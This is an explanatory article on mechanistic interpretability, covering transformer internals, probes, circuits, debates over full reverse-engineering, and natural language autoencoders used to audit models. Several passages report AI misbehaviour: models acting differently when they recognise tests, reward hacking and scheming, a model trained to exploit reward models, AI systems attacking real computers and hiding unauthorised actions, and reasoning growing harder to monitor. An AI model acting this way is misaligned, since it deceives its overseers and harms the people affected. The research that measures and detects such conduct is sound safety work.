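# How completely language models can be reverse-engineered, and how forecasts of progress have fared

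## What it means to reverse-engineer a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers try to work out the procedure a network follows by examining its weights, the fixed numbers that determine how it treats any input, and its activations, the numbers its parts produce on a particular input. Much of this work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers disagree about how completely it can explain a language model, and following that disagreement requires some idea of what is inside such a model and what would count as recovering the procedure it follows.

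A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. No programmer writes the rules for doing this. Programmers choose the architecture, meaning the kinds of arithmetic and their order, and training sets the weights, which start out random. The model predicts the next token in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. This is repeated trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, which quotes the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg comparing the result to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without any idea how it works. Anyone with the finished model's file can print every weight and record every activation, which is more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain.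 But the printout is billions of numbers long and, on its own, nearly useless for predicting what the model will do with a new prompt.

### From a token to a probability

Most current language models use the transformer architecture, which dates from 2017. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet". English requires "are" next, not "is", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

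An embedding table first turns each token into a list of numbers. In GPT-3, a 2020 model, the table has about 50,000 rows of 12,288 numbers each (Made of Bugs, *Transformers for software engineers*). The row for "cabinet" becomes the starting value of a running list of numbers at that token's position, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, the final list is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers added.

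Each layer consists of an attention block and then a feed-forward block, or MLP. Attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. An attention block contains several heads (96 per layer in GPT-3). At the position of "cabinet", a head computes a score for that position and for every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to mix together what it takes from those positions:

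$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices of learned weights. The head adds the result to the stream at "cabinet", where the model has to produce a verb. A head that gives a large weight to "keys" can therefore carry the information that the subject is plural to that position. Some step like this is necessary because the embedding of "cabinet" is the same whatever came before it.

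The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It contains the model's neurons, 49,152 per layer in GPT-3. Each neuron does a simple calculation, and the block's complexity comes from adding up thousands of their outputs. A neuron multiplies the stream by its own input vector to get a single number, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to it (one common choice replaces negative numbers with zero). It scales its own output vector by the result and adds it to the stream.

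After the last layer, the unembedding step multiplies the stream at "cabinet" by one vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives about 50,000 scores. A function called softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives every token a probability, including "is" and "are". This sketch leaves out normalisation and the signals that mark word order. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations.

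### Features, circuits, probes and interventions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's processing, that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. For example, if the stream shifts one way along a direction when the subject is plural and the opposite way when it is singular, that direction represents grammatical number. The term is hard to define precisely. In a 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah considers calling any function of the input a feature, but objects that "car or cat" would then count just as much as "car" does. Requiring that people be able to put a feature into words would exclude anything the network represents that humans have no concept for. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, though he admits that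 this definition is fuzzier.

Features need not line up with neurons. A polysemantic neuron appears to respond to several unrelated things, such as plural nouns and closing brackets. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. This is geometrically possible because a space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. A stream of 12,288 numbers could in principle carry 100,000 features with a little interference between them. Researchers still dispute whether real models work this way.

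A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the supposed overlap by rewriting activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. At "keys" it might return one entry for plural nouns and another for things to do with locks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation. For example, a circuit might consist of the neurons that detect a plural at "keys", the head that copies this information to "cabinet", and the neurons there that make "are" more likely.

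To test claims about any of these, researchers rely on probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property from activations. For grammatical number it can be as simple as

$$p(\text{singular}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot r + b)$$

where $r$ is the list of activations at a noun, $\theta$ and $b$ are fitted to labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An intervention changes an internal activation and observes the effect on the output. For instance, a researcher can run the model on "The key to the cabinet", copy some of the activations into a run on "The keys to the cabinet", and see whether "is" becomes more likely.

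A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. The activations may hold what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which no later computation uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a setting in which a probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 74% of trials where the model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate of chance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could often read a concept's parent category from certain directions in the model Qwen3 14B, but that altering those directions had only a weak effect on the model's predictions.

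Intervening on a model's activations can provide evidence that the model uses the information a probe finds. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, tested this on BERT, an older transformer that fills in blanks in a sentence. They trained a probe for number, removed the direction it found from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could recover number. Erasing number at the subject noun made BERT worse at choosing the verb form. Erasing the directions that carry number in verbs, again at the noun, did not hurt performance. BERT therefore encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs, and a researcher who had only verb probes would have been wrong about which directions matter at the noun. Erasure may remove more than the intended property, but because erasing the verb directions did no harm,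 the results suggest that general damage was not the cause here.

Interventions can also correct a model's errors. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how Giulianelli and colleagues, in 2018, used a probe for grammatical number to slightly adjust the activations of an earlier kind of network, which improved its subject-verb agreement.

### Four degrees of recovery

"Reverse-engineering" can mean anything from training a successful probe to building a full replacement for the model, and people who disagree about its prospects sometimes mean different things by it. A single example, a model's choice between "is" and "are", is enough to distinguish four of these meanings.

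The least demanding is reading out a property. In this example, a researcher shows that a probe at "cabinet", or at the blank where the verb belongs, can detect whether the subject was singular or plural. Lasri and colleagues found that the blank in BERT holds no number information at the embedding, as expected, but that by the middle layers a linear probe can remove nearly all uncertainty about the subject's number. This doesn't show how the information got there or whether anything depends on it.

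The next step is to show a causal role. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for directions in a layer that are highly active and influence the choice of verb, and found that a single axis was enough in six language models. Flipping the activations along that axis on the prompt "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. This shows that the model uses the axis, but it does not identify which components write grammatical number onto it or which ones convert that into a verb.

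Describing the circuit for one task means naming those components and what each contributes. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how pythia-1b, an open model with a billion parameters, makes the verb agree with the subject in sentences that begin like "The keys to the cabinet". They traced most of the agreement signal to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, the head moves the subject's grammatical number to the position where the verb should come, and the other eight neurons act there. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Yao and colleagues do not regard the circuit as the complete mechanism, because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

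Even a flawless agreement circuit would leave almost everything else about the model unexplained, including why it might continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "in" or "that" instead of a verb. The most demanding standard is to replace the whole model with a description that behaves the same on every prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the field's aim as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. People must also be able to follow the description, since otherwise a second copy of the weights would meet the standard.

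Such descriptions exist for very small transformers. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers can only map each token to a guess about the next, so it is a table of word pairs and would treat "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet" identically. A model with one layer of attention and no neurons adds tables of patterns with a gap in them, such as "keys … cabinet are", which could favour the right verb. Neurons make a model much harder to describe. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with neurons into many simple pieces. They trained the pieces so that only a few should matter on any one input, and so that removing the rest, even in the combination an adversary would choose, should leave the output intact. The model has 67 million parameters, against GPT-3's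 175 billion, and dividing the weights into pieces does not yet explain what all of them do together.

### The comparison with decompiling a program

Software engineers face a similar task when they have a compiled program, the binary instructions a processor runs, but no source code. Elhage and colleagues used this comparison to introduce their work on transformers. They wanted to reverse-engineer a network the way a programmer turns a complicated binary back into readable source code. In Olah's more detailed version of the comparison, weights correspond to the binary, the architecture to the processor, activations to the contents of memory, and neurons or feature directions to variables.

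He also uses it to argue that people could understand a language model by studying its weights. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, so nobody could understand the model by cataloguing what it does with each one. An operating system also has too many possible inputs to catalogue, but engineers can understand it because its code is a finite description that covers all of them. A network's weights are a finite description too. On this view, the central problem is to find the variables, since an instruction that adds 5 to x means nothing to a reader who does not know what x is.

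Decompiling is itself only partly successful. Compilation discards the names and types of variables, and *Decaf* (2026), a paper on using neural networks as decompilers, reports that thirty years of research have produced tools that recover only some of this information. Networks are also harder to reverse-engineer than compiled programs. Most bytes in a computer's memory stand for one thing, whereas many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they stand for several. The individual numbers in the residual stream need not mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices that interact with it without changing the model's behaviour. Networks can also be redundant. Quanta Magazine describes models with several independent clusters of components that do the same job, and cases where researchers switched off one component and others took over its function. This makes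 it risky to infer what a component does from what happens without it.

A model's behaviour does not determine its weights. Schiffman trained three small transformers on the same artificial task from different random starting points. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, and their weights bore almost no resemblance to one another, though a three-dimensional slice of each model's activations carried the same computation. Different compilers also turn one source file into different binaries, so this alone does not rule out comparing language models to compiled programs. A more serious difference is that a binary is compiled from source code, so the designers of neural decompilers can compile programs they already have and compare the decompiler's output with the original. A language model trained on ordinary text has no original source, so it is not obvious what a complete recovery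 would have to match beyond the model's own behaviour.

Some researchers conclude that a nearly complete, readable account of a language model is still attainable and worth pursuing. Others would settle for partial accounts that answer particular questions. A third group holds that a full description is unattainable, or that it would be too large and strange to count as understanding.

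## The case that a model can be described almost completely

The idea that people could describe a network almost completely comes from work on image classifiers. Starting in 2018, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. They found neurons that detect curves, floppy ears and wheels, and could read the weights between them as procedures for recognising things, which was more order than they had expected. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims: networks consist of features that people can understand, weights connect those features into circuits that people can also understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called the claims speculative and stated them strongly on purpose, noting that one of Theodor Schwann's three claims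 about cells, made in 1839, turned out to be badly wrong.

Two more recent essays defend this ambition for language models. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. That same month, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers can study a network's neurons directly, without first untangling them with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder.

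None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but it rests on four premises: training favours reusable structure; that structure divides into parts that people can name; those parts combine into circuits that people can read from the weights; and researchers can extend this work from a few circuits to a whole model. If all four hold, people can describe the model with a finite list of parts and connections that they can follow.

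### What would refute each premise

Training rewards correct predictions, not readability, so it isn't obvious why a trained network should be orderly. People who hold this view answer that reusing features is useful to the network. In InceptionV1, the same curve detectors feed into later neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. There is a curve detector for each orientation, and the weights that build the detectors rotate with the orientation.

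This premise would be false if training mostly stored arbitrary combinations. Cammarata thinks superposition, as researchers usually understand it, would amount to that, because each neuron would group almost unrelated things. He proposes instead that neurons grow by "recursive generalization", as when one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". If superposition is right, a network with less room should have more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata instead expects coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars, and reports finding them in image models.

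Olah accepts superposition but doesn't count it against the premise. In *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), he treats it as hiding the order in a network, and expects the order to reappear once researchers untangle the overlap. If they succeeded and found no order, that would count against his view. Finding that every network had its own peculiar parts would matter less. Researchers would then have to concentrate on a few important models and, as *Zoom In* puts it, hope they stop changing every year.

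The claim that a model's parts can be named is hard to refute. Some neurons in InceptionV1 puzzled Olah and colleagues until they worked out that each responds to fine detail on one side of a region and smoothness on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Nobody had guessed that such a detector would exist. After a few cases like this, it is easy to assume that every unexplained neuron just hasn't been explained yet, but under that assumption no observation could count against the claim.

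Requiring descriptions to make predictions avoids this problem. Gao proposes replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from the written explanations, then checking whether the model still performs as well. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, lists three findings that would have counted against treating neurons as the parts: single neurons rarely have identifiable roles, they respond strongly to inputs too varied for any short description, or the descriptions are too loose to predict when and how strongly a neuron fires. The paper reports that the neurons of one Qwen model mostly pass these tests. The premise could still have been true if they had failed, because Olah and colleagues always allowed features to be directions across many neurons. It is false only if no way of dividing up the network gives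 parts with predictive descriptions.

The test for understanding a circuit is whether a researcher can predict, from reading its weights, the effect of editing them. Curve detectors are a clear example. Each has positive weights from earlier, cruder curve detectors arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. Olah and colleagues set such weights by hand and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. Polysemantic neurons make weights much harder to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is effectively 25 connections.

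The circuits premise would fail if the named connections worked only with the help of a large remainder that nobody could describe. Even the curve circuit has many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand. Gao wants researchers to use stricter tests such as causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. He admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics devised so far. He takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room for measurable progress. It also means that no explanation has yet met the standard for a complete description.

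People who hold this view rely most on hope when it comes to scale. Researchers can study features instead of cataloguing every possible pattern of activations, but a large language model may have millions of features. Olah hopes that the features are organized too, since a database with millions of entries is manageable if the entries follow a pattern. One family he mentions consists of neurons for a given token in a given language. He also considers having AI systems do the work, and Cammarata likewise wants experiments "at agentic scale". Olah would accept automation if necessary but would prefer an account that people can check, partly because he is wary of trusting one AI system to audit another.

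This premise would be false if the number of parts kept growing with model size and no higher-level order appeared. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by inneratom-ai (2026) reports that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. The amount of work can therefore grow even as the percentage falls. This doesn't settle whether the premise is false, because twenty times as many neurons might not be twenty times harder to understand if they form orderly families.

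### Why a partial account might not be enough

Olah wants completeness mainly because safety requires claims such as "this model will never manipulate people". Machine learning normally measures average performance on some collection of inputs, which cannot establish that something will never happen. A complete set of features would give researchers a finite list to check. They would have to show that no feature representing deception plays a part in the circuits that determine what the model tells its users. Checking that no such feature exists would not work, because a model needs one to follow a spy novel. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

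Cammarata estimates that only about 2–4% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in one Qwen model are not yet understood. That would be excellent coverage for most purposes, but a guarantee about what the model never does would have to cover those neurons as well. A sceptical commenter on Gao's post argues that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model overturns the answer. The commenter concludes that full understanding is unattainable. People who hold the ambitious view can accept the reasoning and take it as a reason to leave as little unexplained as possible.

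They also argue that people who look only for what they expect are easily misled. Olah gives the example of a researcher who trains a probe for dog heads on an image model. The probe will succeed at a layer that contains only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog head very well. The researcher will wrongly conclude that the layer already has a dog-head detector. With an account built up from small, verified circuits, researchers could check such conclusions.

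Gao compares the difference to two ways of debugging a program. A programmer can add print statements and infer the problem from a few values at a time, or can open a debugger and see the whole state at once, which often reveals several false assumptions nobody had thought to question. Gao has in mind cases where observing a model's behaviour cannot show which hypothesis is true, such as whether the model is scheming (hiding its real aims while appearing to cooperate).

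Gao's other reason is that future AI will probably differ a lot from current models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. He compares using such methods to changing vaguely relevant settings in broken software until it runs. Somebody who knows why a method works has a better chance of predicting which changes will break it. Another commenter on his post adds that selecting models based on an internal warning signal favors models that evade it. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause instead, which the commenter says may be more robust.

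Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible". He still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, because understanding a small system thoroughly can help researchers understand a larger one. If somebody produced an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, studying it would teach researchers a lot about how to produce an interpretable GPT-2. They might find recurring patterns and build faster methods around them. They could also test the assumptions behind tools such as sparse autoencoders on a model they already understood.

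Induction heads are a precedent of sorts. They are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Elhage and colleagues described them in two-layer models without neurons. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery led to better designs for state space models, a different kind of language model. This did not require a complete account of a large transformer.

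### Training a model to be readable

If existing models are too tangled, researchers could train less tangled ones. Olah and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) pursued it. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every neuron can read from and write to every number in the residual stream, so training can spread one concept over hundreds of those numbers. After each training step, Gao and colleagues keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, which leaves about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. A neuron with few connections cannot spread a concept widely, so training tends to produce neurons with narrower jobs.

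They measure readability on simple Python tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they remove as much of the model as they can while it still performs well, then count the remaining connections. Fewer connections should make a circuit easier to read, though they acknowledge that the count is only a proxy.

For a model of a given size, zeroing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights improves both, since each neuron then has fewer connections and training has more freedom in placing them. A sparse model's circuits are roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicts equally well, but the sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They want sparse models to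 study, up to about the level of GPT-3.

Understanding a sparse model doesn't show that ordinary dense models can be understood. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other at every layer. A researcher can then change a feature in the sparse model, translate the change, and see whether the dense model's output shifts as expected. Gao and colleagues call their results with bridges preliminary.

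### Whether small successes carry over

The obvious objection is that these results come from toy examples. The sparse models were trained only on Python code, and the tasks have two possible answers. Gao and colleagues themselves say that more capable models might do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

They reply that sparse and dense models may share the same basic circuits. One of their sparse models tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They correctly predicted that a long enough list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. This is good evidence that a finding can carry over from a sparse model to a dense one, but the dense models were also small, so it is only weak evidence about larger models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse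 Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also found that the similarity is limited, since people can explain many individual weights in sparse models but not in dense ones.

Cammarata argues that the toy models were the problem. He says InceptionV1 was hard to interpret because its architecture prevented the later layers from learning well. Newer designs that fixed this also made the neurons easier to interpret, and he reports similar clarity in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

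Jacob Hilton of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center draws nearly the opposite lesson from very small models. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes networks that his colleagues trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they have not reached the same understanding of one with 432 parameters, which processes ten numbers in turn using 16 neurons.

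Hilton and Cammarata reach different conclusions partly because they use different standards of understanding. Cammarata counts the neurons whose function people can state. Hilton requires an explanation that lets someone estimate the model's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. He then adds up the surprise, in bits, from unexplained coincidences in the calculation and from any gap between the estimate and the true accuracy. He considers the model fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. A person could label every neuron in the 432-parameter network and still not meet Hilton's standard.

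Hilton thinks supporters of the ambitious view have spent too much effort on partial accounts of enormous models, but he does not conclude that the view is wrong. He thinks people will probably need to find networks of a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can fully understand one with billions. Meeting even his easier target, an estimate as accurate as random testing gives with the same amount of computation, would be a major breakthrough for the 432-parameter network. In his August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, he still described that target as surprisingly difficult.

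For large models, Gao and colleagues suggest the less demanding goal of training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow range of inputs that matters for safety, such as those involving deception or refusals. They accept that this might not amount to ambitious reverse-engineering of a leading model's behaviour.

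## The case for partial understanding aimed at particular questions

People who hold the pragmatic view think researchers can answer important questions about a language model while most of it remains unexplained. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this view in 2025. Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand models fully, described a similar change of priorities in December 2026.

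*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which the DeepMind team explains its decision, takes its main example from Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers responded with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to or subtracted from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They derived a vector for awareness of being tested from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

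The researchers understood what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5 very incompletely, but well enough to show that the 0% was misleading. The 8% is less certain, because subtracting the vector only partly solved the problem and may have had side effects, which the DeepMind team considers a core difficulty in this kind of work.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Nanda's team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious research, including its own. Sparse autoencoders had a persistent reconstruction error, and redundancy between components made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models designed to be readable showed no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the leading ones. Newer models also spread their work over long written reasoning, conversations and calls to software tools, so explaining how a model picks one token covers very little of what it does.

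Meanwhile, models had begun to show hints of scheming and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring), so there was more to investigate. Researchers had also learned to train such behaviour into models on purpose, which lets them check their methods against a known answer.

The team's main priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, to go well. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it thinks AGI could plausibly arrive in two to five. Someone confident that AGI is much further off has less reason to hurry, though the team argues that frequent checks against reality also speed up long-term research.

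The team starts each project from a stepping-stone goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests. Nobody can study those models yet, so the team picks something it can measure on a current one, which it calls a proxy task. An example is whether researchers can suppress a behaviour that depends on the model recognising a test. They try simple methods first, including prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and invent new ones only if those fail. Researchers may also follow their curiosity, but the team aims to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that would validate their findings.

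The team's experience with sparse autoencoders did much to persuade it that it needed such tasks. It spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to represent any activation in a readable form. Researchers measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a small number of dictionary entries. The scores improved. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but the team could tell little from a smaller error about what an imperfect autoencoder could do. By its own account, the team learned little about its original question in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared.

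Tests on downstream tasks, the practical jobs the tool was supposed to help with, were more informative. One test compared an ordinary probe, which classifies inputs using the raw activations, with a sparse autoencoder probe, which uses a few dictionary entries instead. Because people could interpret the autoencoder probe, the team expected it to hold up better on examples unlike its training data, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, they did no better than the vector from one pair of prompts.

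Autoencoders helped researchers find things they had not thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. The team concluded that autoencoders are good for discovery, but that a researcher who already knows what to look for is better off building a dataset of examples. It gave autoencoders a lower priority because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment.

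These results are good evidence about whether autoencoders are useful, but weaker evidence about whether their entries are the real parts of a model. A correct account of how a model represents grammatical number might be no better for detecting plural nouns than a probe fitted to labelled examples, since the probe is fitted only for that task. The team nevertheless wants to judge ambitious research by how much it improves performance on tasks, and admits that this may be its more controversial claim. Someone who wants a complete account for its own sake, or as the basis for a guarantee, has little reason to accept that standard.

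The team calls ambitious work one bet among several and doesn't argue that it should stop. It cannot rule out that such work would succeed with more time. The interviewer Robert Wiblin attributed a more pessimistic view to Nanda, that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

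One reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. They can catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but only if the model reasons there. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will have a greater need for monitors that inspect activations.

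The team also has real incidents to explain. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions their instructions did not allow. Investigators want to know why the model acted as it did, and Lindsey regards this as a natural question for interpretability. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved hard, but turning activations into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to build production monitors on it. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

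It still does some basic science. It studies how models generalise, meaning how training in some situations shapes what they do in others, and has started to describe their cognition at several levels of abstraction. A complete list of components is no longer the main aim.

### Translating activations into sentences

A sparse autoencoder returns a list of dictionary entries, each of which someone still has to interpret, whereas a natural language autoencoder returns a few short passages of text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built natural language autoencoders from copies of the model under study.

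The process starts with one activation, the residual stream at a single token in a middle or late layer. A copy of the model called the verbalizer receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the embedding of one special token would normally go. It then writes a description of at most about 500 tokens. A second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, without seeing the activation or the original text, and tries to produce the same list of numbers. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

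$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's description of it, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt to recover $h$ from $z$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries different descriptions and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A description scores well if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it, so nobody has to label activations with their correct meanings.

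This objective doesn't reward readable text, so the two copies could in principle develop a code that people can't read. In early experiments, some of them began producing garbled text while their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written of short pieces of text. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average activation and 100% is a perfect reconstruction. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%.

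To check for a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. The summaries could still have biased the descriptions, because the summary prompt asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about".

Editing a description tests whether its content affects the model's output. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the couplet. At the end of that line, the description already mentioned "rabbit" as a rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the added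 difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". But the method worked only about half the time, and replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The most convincing practical result concerns early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model replied in Russian, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

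### What the audits found

The researchers also tested whether the tool could help expose a hidden motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about 52 supposed flaws, including a preference for chocolate in recipes, from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. An AI agent then investigated the model to find the motive behind its many odd habits.

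In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time when it had natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data. Without the autoencoders, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

Other results from the audit narrow the claim. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced terms about exploiting reward models, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. The autoencoder mostly helped connect odd habits to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the fictional study almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing.

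Anthropic also looked for signs that Claude recognised it was being tested without saying so. The descriptions showed such signs on 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, 16% of the time in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while writing code, and less than 1% of the time in real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

The difference between tests and real use supports the idea that the descriptions track something real. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of any one of them referred to a test. The 26% figure is the share of responses counted this way, not the model's own estimate of the chance that it is in a test or an exact rate of awareness. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, this method found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing.

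### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about an activation, such as which language the text is in. Developers train it on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know from the surrounding text. The oracle is convenient for someone with a specific question, but developers can train it only on cases where they can find out what the activation should contain.

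An oracle can also guess a likely answer from the question. Asked whether the model represents the user as Russian, it may say yes because the question makes that plausible. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings raised or lowered scores by as much as 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers caution that they used a narrow dataset and a minimal training recipe, which probably made both problems worse.

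A natural language autoencoder is given no question that could hint at the answer, so its early references to Russian were more persuasive than a "yes" from an oracle would have been.

### The Jacobian lens

Both of these methods require training another language model. The Jacobian lens takes much less compute. It takes an activation and returns a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, either immediately or later. It improves on an older method called the logit lens, which applies the unembedding step to a middle layer as if it were the last. The logit lens works well near the end of a model but poorly in earlier layers, which represent information in a different format.

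A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when someone makes a tiny change to each input. Here the inputs are the numbers in the residual stream at one layer, and the outputs are the numbers in the final stream. The table differs from prompt to prompt, because later layers use the same information in different ways. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses an average:

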